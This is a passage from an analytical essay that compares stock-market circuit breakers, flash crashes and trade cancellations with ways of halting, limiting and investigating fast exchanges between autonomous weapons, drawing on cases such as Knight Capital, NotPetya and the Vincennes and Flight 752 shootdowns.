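China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known warning about circuit breakers. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market hit the limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators withdrew the rule. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell at once.

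*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and that they delayed price adjustment. Evidence on the magnet effect is less consistent. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that when a halt was near, volatility in Chinese index futures stayed stable but sudden price jumps became more likely.

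Halts can also remove information that other traders need. On the morning of 24 August 2015, nearly half of the shares held by US exchange-traded funds had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of safeguards against panic selling. Without those prices, traders struggled to value the funds. Fund prices fell sharply and set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. When trading resumed, one exchange's narrow price bands limited how fast the funds could recover and may have caused more halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Donohue had warned in 2010 that halting individual shares could distort index values and discourage market makers in related products.

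In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in ten days. Hui Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction beforehand and that the market would probably have coped without the halts. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly suggests, based on a theoretical model, that tying halts to volatility would weaken the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that halts can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate.

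### What a halt relies on

A market halt needs a neutral operator. The exchange's computers stop matching orders, so no trader has to trust another to stop. The trigger is a public price that the exchange itself records. The halt must also apply to everyone at once, or sellers can move to other venues, as they did on 6 May.

Finally, whoever acts last before the halt should gain little lasting advantage. A trader who sells just before a pause may get a better price, but the other traders still have their money and holdings when the market reopens. The magnet effect shows that people rush to act first when a halt could make them lose more than a better price.

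These conditions make a halt possible, but people still have to use the time well. Buyers came back during the 2010 halt, whereas commanders in a military pause would have to find out what had happened and decide not to continue.

### Limits each side builds into its own systems

A military can limit its own weapons without a neutral operator or an agreement. It could require human approval after a certain number of shots, or switch weapons off outside a set area. Exchanges already apply similar limits to individual traders. In 2010, CME capped the size of E-mini orders and rejected messages from any trading program that had sent too many in three seconds, until its rate dropped. Such a limit can stop one faulty program while everyone else keeps trading.

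In the earlier example of limited ammunition, two sides with 100 missiles each answered every salvo with 1.2 times as many missiles, and both ran out. Suppose side A's system must stop after 20 missiles and wait for a person. A fires ten and B answers with 12. A fires its remaining ten and B again answers with 12. A then stops, so B has nothing to answer, and the two sides have fired 44 missiles instead of 200. If a round trip takes two seconds, the exchange ends after three seconds, much sooner than a person could have stopped it.

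The limit works here because B only replies. If B wanted a war, it could use decoys to draw out A's 20 missiles and then attack while A waited for approval. A could reduce this danger by exempting weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles. Even so, limits can create gaps in a defence, just as trading firms' automatic pauses created gaps in the stock market in 2010.

A rival also can't easily check that the limit exists. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look identical to a remotely controlled one, that no state would let others inspect its weapons' software, and that engineers could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. So one side's limits can prevent a runaway exchange without reassuring the other side.

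### Agreed rules, hotlines and distance

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. It requires ships to keep clear of one another and forbids simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement removes some of the events that could start a battle, but it does not halt one that has begun.

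Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might forbid armed drones from flying directly at another country's ships, for example, or require them to turn away at a certain distance. Programmers could write such rules into the control software, so compliance would not depend on a captain's restraint. But the rules would have to be precise enough for two navies' programmers to interpret them the same way.

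*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls measures like these confidence-building because they reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than by limiting weapons. It suggests they may be more realistic for now than formal arms control, since governments are still working out how they want to use military AI.

A hotline lets leaders talk once something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set up theirs after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If it takes five minutes to write, send and read a message, a hotline is useless during a missile exchange that lasts nine seconds. Leaders could still use it afterwards to stop people from ordering a second attack, which may be more important.

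AI could make those conversations harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites the policy researcher Chris Meserole's argument that governments usually settle misunderstandings by discussing evidence until they agree on an explanation. If an AI system attacked by mistake, its owner might be unable to explain why or guarantee that it would not happen again, which would make an apology less convincing than one for a pilot's error.

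Governments could instead agree on an electronic stop signal that both sides' weapons obey. The signal would be fast enough, and encryption could make it hard for a third party to forge. But neither side would have much reason to trust it. An attacker could send the signal just after launching its own missiles, or ignore a signal from the other side. Even if both sides meant to comply, one might stop 30 seconds before the other, and if the other was firing every two seconds, 15 shots would go unanswered.

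Distance is a simpler way to create a pause. Two swarms that start 30 kilometres apart and fly at 50 metres a second need at least five minutes to meet. Both sides can measure the distance by radar, without inspecting each other's software. But a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second would cover 30 kilometres in 30 seconds, so the distance needed depends on the weapons the swarms carry.

Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to limit or rule out encounters between swarms, and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubted that any country able to build such swarms would accept it, because the country would have to give up too much military capability. A rule that applied only to peacetime patrols would restrict military capability less than one that also applied in war, and might be easier to negotiate.

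### A treaty-based escalation metric

Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, propose the closest military equivalent of a market-wide halt. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too fast, software required by treaty would pause or scale back offensive action by every autonomous weapon and AI decision aid. Surveillance systems would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. This precaution is sensible because traders coped badly without share prices in August 2015.

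The three acknowledge that a stock exchange can halt trading because it controls the market, and that combat has no central control. They also accept that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the halt, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. To address these problems, they would make the metric sensitive to subtler aggression and let defenders reply in proportion.

The second remedy could recreate the problem if both sides see themselves as the defender, since proportionate replies kept the two patrols in the earlier example shooting at each other. The suggested factors also wouldn't detect a flash war quickly, because troop numbers and battlefronts change over hours or weeks and might not change at all during a nine-second missile exchange.

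Counting launches would be faster, but could encourage rapid fire. Suppose the halt takes effect after 50 combined launches. If each side fires one missile a minute, the halt comes after 25 minutes, with 25 launches each. If one side fires four a minute and the other still fires one, it comes after ten minutes, with 40 launches against ten. Each side therefore has a reason to speed up. If both fire four a minute, the halt comes after just over six minutes, with 25 launches each. The rule would still cap the damage, which could make it worthwhile, but it would leave less time to think. Unlike price moves caused by the magnet effect in markets, the destruction would remain after the pause.

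Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for this kind of cooperation. Its inspectors can examine factories and watch stockpiles being destroyed. Nuclear inspectors also had something physical to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, they used radiation detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no comparable way to verify how an AI system will behave, so a government that complied would have to trust that its enemy's software would stop.

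The proposal's most practical suggestion is that the Pentagon simulate escalation and test different halts. Both sides in the simulation should know the threshold that triggers a halt and be able to adapt their tactics to it. Otherwise the simulation would leave out the rush to act before a halt, as Mizuta and Yagi's model did.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A formal group of government experts took over from informal meetings in 2017, by which time 19 governments had called for a ban. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

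The group's drafts have included limits on what autonomous weapons may attack, how long they may operate, and over how wide an area. Limits that a military might otherwise set for itself would become international obligations. They could make runaway exchanges less likely, although the talks have focused more on human control and the protection of civilians than on how opposing machines interact.

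Nuclear arms control, the usual model for such agreements, has weakened. New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

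The proposed compact covers AI in general, and none of its four subjects is a way to halt fighting between opposing weapons. Human oversight would help only if people had enough time and information to use it, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not. Disclosure of incidents could be more useful if governments extended it to military systems. A navy whose drone had fired by mistake would then have an established way to tell its rival, and could cite past reports to show that it admitted such failures.

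## Cancelled trades and military effects that cannot be undone

A halt prevents further damage but does not undo the damage already done. Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike, but they do so sparingly. Many people who sold at very low prices on 6 May 2010 had to accept the loss.

### What recovered after the 2010 crash

"Recovery" can mean that prices return to their earlier level, that an exchange cancels trades, or that somebody compensates those who lost money. Any of these can happen without the others.

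Suppose an investor sold 100 Procter & Gamble shares that day at their low of $39.37. Seven minutes earlier they had been worth about $61.65 each, so the investor lost roughly $2,200. The price soon recovered, but the investor no longer owned the shares and so didn't benefit.

The exchanges did not cancel such sales. Schapiro (2010) told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the exchanges worked out the threshold for cancellation, 60% away from the 2:40 price, as the markets closed that day. The cancelled trades involved only 326 of the 7,878 securities that traded, according to the CFTC and SEC, and none of the 326 was a Dow stock.

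Exchanges typically used a threshold of 10% to 20% for isolated errors. The 60% threshold they used for the flash crash left about 87,000 trades standing at prices 10% to 60% below those of 2:40. The regulators' figures imply that the sellers received about $656 million for shares that had been worth $107 million to $210 million more. The shares in the cancelled trades had been worth $212 million in total, so the losses that stood were probably at least half as large as those the exchanges reversed.

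The outcome was especially arbitrary near the threshold. Someone whose $40 share sold for $16 got it back, while someone whose share sold for $16.50 lost $23.50.

Cancellation can also hurt the people who helped end the crash. Schapiro pointed out that it left investors unrewarded for buying when everyone else was selling. They could also lose money. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and resold them at $38 as the price recovered. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes 1,000 shares that now cost $40 each, so it loses $2,000 instead of making $23,000.

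The regulators' final report concluded that traders can be less willing to supply liquidity when they are unsure whether trades will be cancelled, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The prospect of cancellation can therefore discourage the buying that brings prices back. Clearer cancellation rules took effect that September.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

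Those clearer rules nearly put Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, out of business two years later. Knight was installing new software in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August 2012 some incoming orders activated it. The old code was designed to stop trading once it had filled an order, but Knight had since moved the function that tracked how much of the order had been filled.

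In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The error unfolded slowly enough for people to stop it, but they did not know what was wrong. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages. As the losses grew, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

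Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said that "by any definition this was an error", but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks with the widest price swings. Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the trades and did not get it. CMS's *SEC* (2012) summarises a statement in which Schapiro said that clear rules on cancellation had given the market certainty. The firms that had traded with Knight could keep their gains, so they had less reason to avoid trading the next time prices looked strange.

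Knight lost more than $460 million. Much of the loss seems to have come from buying shares at prices its own orders had pushed up and then selling them for less after prices returned to normal, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

A group of investors rescued Knight within days by investing about $400 million at roughly $1.50 a share. This kept the firm in business but did not compensate existing shareholders, who lost 70% of their equity, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

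One faulty system caused Knight's losses, so this was not a flash crash. But it is strong evidence that trades are harder to reverse than the comparison with war suggests. Nobody disputed that the trades were mistakes, and Knight could appeal to a regulator, yet most of the trades stood. The clearer difference from war is that Knight lost money, which other people could replace over a weekend.

### How far military effects can be reversed

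Some military effects end as soon as the attacker stops, while others are permanent.

| Effect | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The jammer stops | Harm that occurred while radars or radios were useless |
| Temporary denial of service (flooding a computer with requests) | The flood stops, or the victim filters it out | Missed messages and lost time |
| Encrypted data | A working key or a backup | Doubt about whether the data are intact |
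| Wiped data | A backup | Loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Destroyed equipment | A replacement, often after months or years | A weaker force in the meantime |
| Revealed secrets | Nothing, though the owner can change codes or frequencies | The enemy's knowledge |
| Lost surprise | Nothing, though the attacker can develop a new method | A better-prepared enemy |
| Deaths | Nothing | Grief, anger and pressure to respond |

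A reversible effect can still be very dangerous. Jamming a ship's radar for ten minutes doesn't damage the radar, but a missile could sink the ship in that time.

Losing the element of surprise can speed up a conflict even if nobody has been hurt. A victim that discovers one cyber weapon may fix flaws that the attacker's other weapons rely on. The attacker then has a reason to use those weapons before they stop working.

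#### A cyberattack that nobody could recall

On 27 June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya struck government offices and infrastructure in Ukraine. Fortune (2018) explained that it essentially destroyed victims' data, though it looked like ransomware, which encrypts data and demands payment for the key. Fortune also explained that it could spread without anyone clicking on a link. It reached the rest of Europe, the United States, Australia and Russia.

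The damage from NotPetya had little to do with Ukraine's military. The victims included about 80 medical facilities in a Pennsylvania health system, according to an indictment published by the U.S. Department of Justice. The shipping company Maersk suffered weeks of disruption and estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million, gCaptain reported. Estimates of the worldwide cost reach $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

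US prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility and noted that the program had infected Russian computers too. The prosecutors also said that its makers had designed it to spread indiscriminately, so its reach may have been more reckless than accidental. Its makers had no evident way to recall it. NotPetya is good evidence that a cyberattack can do lasting damage far from its target, but it did not involve opposing machines triggering each other.

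#### Attacks designed to be reversible

*Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) proposes weapons that would work more like real ransomware. An attacker could encrypt an enemy's data and hand over the key when the fighting ended, or withhold important data while keeping a copy to return. Unlike damaged hardware, damaged data and programs can be repaired by rewriting them.

An attack that encrypts data might give both sides a reason to restore the old state, because the victim wants its data back and the attacker can offer the key in exchange for a ceasefire. These incentives resemble those of a patient buyer in a falling market, who profits if prices recover, more closely than any that a missile strike creates.

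However, the victim has to believe that the key exists and works. During the attack, reversible encryption may look exactly like NotPetya. A military that loses its command network could assume that an invasion is about to start, and automated defences might retaliate before anyone mentions a key. Commanders might also use reversible attacks more freely because they seem safe.

The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) considers reversible cyber operations as a bargaining tool, but warns that cyber operations can have unpredictable effects and cause serious harm in a crisis. Its arguments are mostly deductive, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

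### Why permanent losses affect escalation

The 2010 rebound relied on buyers who could profit from low prices. Sellers who had lost money had no comparable reason to retaliate, because they did not know who had bought their shares and would have gained nothing by hurting the buyer.

A deadly attack cannot be undone, and retaliation can seem worthwhile to leaders who are angry or fear that doing nothing will invite another attack. The losses therefore continue to influence decisions after the shooting stops.

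The earlier model of reply and counter-reply left this out, because each side answered only the latest activity. Suppose each side now also responds to the losses it has not been able to repair:

reply = 0.8 × latest salvo + 0.1 × total unrepaired losses.

Each shot causes one unit of loss, and the first side opens with ten shots. If both sides can repair everything before they reply, the second term is zero.

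| Salvo | Size if losses are repaired at once | Size if losses are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 15.6 |

With permanent losses, the exchange shrinks at first and then grows. Someone who saw only the first three salvos might conclude that it was dying out. In this model, any positive weight on permanent losses eventually makes the exchange grow, unless one side runs out of weapons.

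Real losses can also have the opposite effect, because they may leave a side unable to continue or persuade its leaders that the dispute isn't worth fighting over. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger after a clash between automated forces.

The machines would respond to past losses only if their designers had programmed them to, not out of a desire for revenge. Permanent losses in a nine-second exchange would therefore matter most afterwards, when leaders had to decide whether to send more weapons.

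### Irreversible incidents that did not lead to war

States have often accepted permanent losses without going to war. When a US Patriot battery killed two British airmen in 2003, Britain was never going to retaliate, because the two countries were allies and the shooting was plainly a mistake. Rivals have also shown restraint.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the aircraft's 24 American crew members for 11 days, releasing them after the US government sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death, without accepting blame for the collision. The wording was vague enough for both governments to present the outcome as acceptable.

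In November 2015, a Turkish jet shot down a Russian bomber, and one of the bomber's crew was killed. Russia punished Turkey with economic sanctions instead of attacking it. Relations began to improve the following June, after Turkey's president expressed regret.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. US media reported that American forces carried out a cyberattack on Iranian missile-control computers instead.

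Countries have sometimes paid compensation, but it can come far too late to calm a crisis. A US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and the United States did not agree to pay the victims' families $61.8 million until 1996.

These cases are a serious objection to the idea that irreversible damage leads to uncontrollable escalation. But they are not a random sample, and some other incidents were followed by war. In February 1898 an explosion sank the US battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 people. The cause is still disputed, but many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within about two months.

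In each of the 2001, 2015 and 2019 cases, leaders faced a single incident and had at least several hours to choose a response. A fast exchange between automated forces could produce dozens of incidents before anyone had responded to the first. One side can plausibly call the loss of a single aircraft an accident, but that explanation would be much harder to believe if forty were lost.

Governments could preserve some of the conditions that helped by limiting what automated systems may do in reply. Software might be allowed to jam a hostile drone, for example, while a person would have to approve any response likely to kill someone. Jamming would still be risky, since the other side's weapons might treat it as the start of an attack. But if the software had responded in error, people would have a better chance of ending the confrontation before anyone died.

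## Reconstructing an interaction without a shared record

A government can more easily treat a loss as an accident if it can find out what happened. The 2010 flash crash was close to an ideal case for investigators, because they had the legal power to demand evidence and the parties were not at war. They still needed nearly five months to publish their final account, and researchers were disputing the cause years later.

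### What the 2010 investigators had to work with

The futures part of the inquiry moved quickly because a single exchange had recorded every E-mini order, with the time and the account. CFTC staff first examined the accounts with the ten largest positions on each side of the market. Most had both bought and sold, but the mutual fund's account had only sold. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chair, described this account to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash.

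Share trading was much harder to reconstruct. In their preliminary report of 18 May, the CFTC and SEC said they had price data on over 19 billion traded shares, but the order records listed brokers and not their customers. The SEC had to ask the brokers for identities, and one customer could appear under different names at different firms. Each exchange also kept records in its own format. The agencies offered six working hypotheses and could not completely rule out a typing error, hacking or terrorism. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called the 151-page report "not very illuminating".

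The final report followed on 30 September. Schapiro later said that dozens of economists, financial professionals and data specialists had needed four months to process the information on a few hours of trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012). US authorities did not charge Navinder Sarao until 2015, more than four years after the report.

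Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin explain why good records did not settle the argument over what caused the crash. Nobody can rerun the day with one suspected cause removed, and outside analysts do not have the trading programs' code, so they can see each order but not what prompted it.

The three found an example in the public data feed. As the crash began, reports of trades in the index fund SPY arrived later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed labeled these trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because the prices looked wrong, then returned when the labels showed that the reports were late. Or the rush of trading may have caused the delay, and the exchange's five-second pause may have caused the recovery. To choose between these explanations, analysts would need to know which feeds each program used and what made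 it stop trading, but the firms have not published this.

### The audit trail that followed

On 26 May 2010 the SEC proposed a rule to create a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would let regulators follow each order in US shares and options across every exchange. It adopted the rule in July 2012, and the exchanges submitted a plan for the system in September 2014, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*.

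The original proposal required firms to report in real time. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* notes that the adopted version dropped this requirement, and that the exchanges cannot demand the data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database can therefore help investigators after a crash but cannot help anyone stop one in progress. It also leaves out futures, so it would not have recorded the mutual fund's E-mini sales.

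The Consolidated Audit Trail has been expensive and unpopular. Its annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for sharing the cost, and in March 2026 the SEC approved cuts to how much data the system keeps and processes. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC has also permanently stopped the collection of personally identifiable information, which critics saw as a target for hackers. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

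According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two clocks that meet this standard can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Some ultrafast price jumps last only 25 milliseconds, so timestamps from two firms might not establish which acted first.

### Two logs of one firefight

Opposing forces have no common exchange and no regulator that can demand their files. Suppose armed drones from countries A and B are patrolling the same strait, and A's log contains these entries:

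| Time on A's clock | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:10.0 | Own drone turns left to avoid a fishing boat |
| 14:03:12.0 | B's drone fires |
| 14:03:12.6 | Own drone returns fire |

At least five explanations fit the log equally well, and A has almost none of the records needed to tell them apart. A's officers would probably still call the incident an unprovoked attack.

| Explanation | Most useful missing record | Who has it |
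|---|---|---|
| B's drone malfunctioned | Its fault log and raw sensor data | B |
| It followed an automated rule, such as "fire if a drone turns towards you" | The software and rules loaded that day | B |
| A person ordered the shot | Messages between the drone, its operator and commanders | B |
| A third party sent it a false warning or a forged command | A recording of every signal the drone received | B, and perhaps the third party |
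| B's drone never fired, and A's sensors were wrong | B's ammunition count, or another country's radar data | B or a neighbour |

Evidence that fits every explanation equally well should not change anyone's mind. If A's leaders distrust B and think there is an 80% chance that a person ordered the shot, they should still think so after reading the log, just as leaders who started at 20% should stay there. Each group may still feel that the log has confirmed its view.

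B's drone recorded A's drone turning towards it, and B's log has no record of a fishing boat. Even if both logs are accurate, the two governments could disagree about who started the fight.

B could also publish selectively. Suppose B's log records its own shot at 14:03:12.9, 0.3 seconds later than the time A recorded for A's shot. B could release that one entry as proof that A fired first. But if each clock might be wrong by half a second, the two times do not establish who fired first. Drones often set their clocks by satellite signals, which jamming can block, so these errors are most likely when the two sides are already confronting each other.

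### Two airliners and the records behind the blame

On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf during a fight with Iranian gunboats. US officials first said that the airliner had been descending towards the ship outside the commercial air corridor. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the tapes of the ship's Aegis system that the aircraft had been climbing, inside the corridor, and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had sincerely reported a descent, and Fogarty thought stress had probably distorted how they read their screens.

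This is good evidence for the value of automatic logs, because the Navy's own recordings contradicted its witnesses. But the Navy decided what to release. Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer at the time of the shooting, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The ship's position mattered a great deal to who had provoked whom, though it did not change what the crew saw.

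Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate. About two weeks after the shooting, it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think its leaders did so partly because they believed the United States was entering the war against them. The Navy published its findings a month after Iran accepted the ceasefire.

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. For three days, Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. They admitted the shootdown after Western governments said their intelligence pointed to a missile and videos of the strike had spread online.

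Records that Iran did not control had established what happened, but not why. The airliner's flight recorders, which French specialists did not read until July, could not show why either, because they captured the crew's response to the first explosion but nothing about the missile unit.

Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, so Iran was examining its own armed forces. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran said that the missile crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it. The radar was misaligned by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach a commander and fired without permission.

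That account is plausible, but it relies on records that the Revolutionary Guards kept. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, appointed its own forensic team. The team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it criticised Iran for not supporting its explanation with evidence. Iran's explanation was hard to believe, even if true, because Iran had hidden the missile strike for three days, and many of the victims' relatives still doubt that the shooting was a mistake.

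### Sealed logs and neutral investigators

Altmann and Sauer describe a possible remedy, a digital "glass box" in every relevant weapon. It would securely record all sensor and control data passing between the weapon and its human supervisors. If other governments suspected that a weapon had attacked without human control, its owner would have to give the encrypted records to an international organisation.

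The two proposed this to check compliance with a treaty, but the same records would also help in a crisis like the firefight in the strait. Suppose B hands over a command log that contains no order to fire. Such a log has a 95% chance of appearing if nobody gave an order, but only a 10% chance if somebody did, since the order might have travelled by another route. If A trusts the log, its 80% suspicion of a human order should fall to about 30%. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B would doctor the log to hide an order, its suspicion should fall only to about 70%, so most of the log's value depends on whether B could have changed it.

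Cryptography can help show whether a log has been altered. A weapon could calculate a short code from its log every few seconds and send the code to a neutral organisation. The code would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later altered even one character, the log would no longer match the code. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain, a shared database designed to resist tampering, might serve a similar purpose.

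A matching code proves only that nobody has changed the log since the weapon wrote it. B could feed the box false data. A third party might have deceived the drone's sensors, in which case an unaltered log would contain a convincing warning of an attack that never happened. A drone that keeps radio silence couldn't send the codes, and its box might end up on the seabed.

Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle. An enemy could learn from sensor logs how far a drone can see, what it overlooks and what makes it fire, and use that to bait it. B might agree to release only the logs from the minute around the shot, but those would leave out an instruction that an officer had loaded the day before.

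Governments could start by sharing less sensitive data. A's radar has already tracked B's drone, so B reveals little by releasing the drone's flight path, and A can check that path against its radar track. If they match, A has some reason to believe the rest of what B says.

Neutral investigators could go further by examining secret files and publishing only their conclusions, but they would still depend on being given access to them. When the UN's aviation agency investigated the loss of Flight 655, it relied largely on the US Navy for information about events aboard *Vincennes*.

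#### Weapons that learn

Even a complete log may not explain what a learning system did. If B's drone used a neural network to recognise attacks, the log might contain the camera image, a 97% score for "attack" and the command to fire, but these would not explain why the image scored 97%.

Investigators could learn more by rerunning the network on the same images with the turn or the sun's reflection removed, to see whether it still fired. Such an experiment is impossible for the 2010 crash, because nobody can reassemble all the programs that were trading that afternoon. Rerunning the network would require the exact version that was used, so a drone that kept learning on patrol would need to save a copy of its network before each change. B would have to either run the tests itself, in which case A might not believe the results, or give outsiders one of its most valuable secrets.

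The tests could also miss causes that lay in the interaction between the two systems. If the trouble came from how A's drone reacted to each move by B's network, the network might behave sensibly in every rerun against a recorded opponent. To reproduce the trouble, investigators would need to run both sides' software in the same simulation.

### What leaders could settle during a crisis

In the first hours after a clash, leaders could find out whether the shooting had stopped, where each side's forces were and how many people had died. Satellites and radar might show who had fired. But leaders would probably not learn the cause that quickly. Investigating the 2010 flash crash took months, even though regulators could demand the evidence and the suspected seller was not an enemy.

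They would therefore have to choose a response that made sense under several explanations. B could ground every drone of the type that fired, tell A that it had done so, and preserve the software and logs before anyone installed an update. Grounding the drones would prevent a repeat whether the cause was a malfunction, a badly written rule or a forged signal. B would also lose the use of those drones, which would make the grounding more credible than an apology alone.

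A could watch what happened next without seeing any of B's files. If B's ships and aircraft also opened fire after the drones had landed, a fault in the drones would be a much less likely explanation. If nothing else happened, A still wouldn't know why the first drone had fired, but it would have less reason to act before the investigators had finished.
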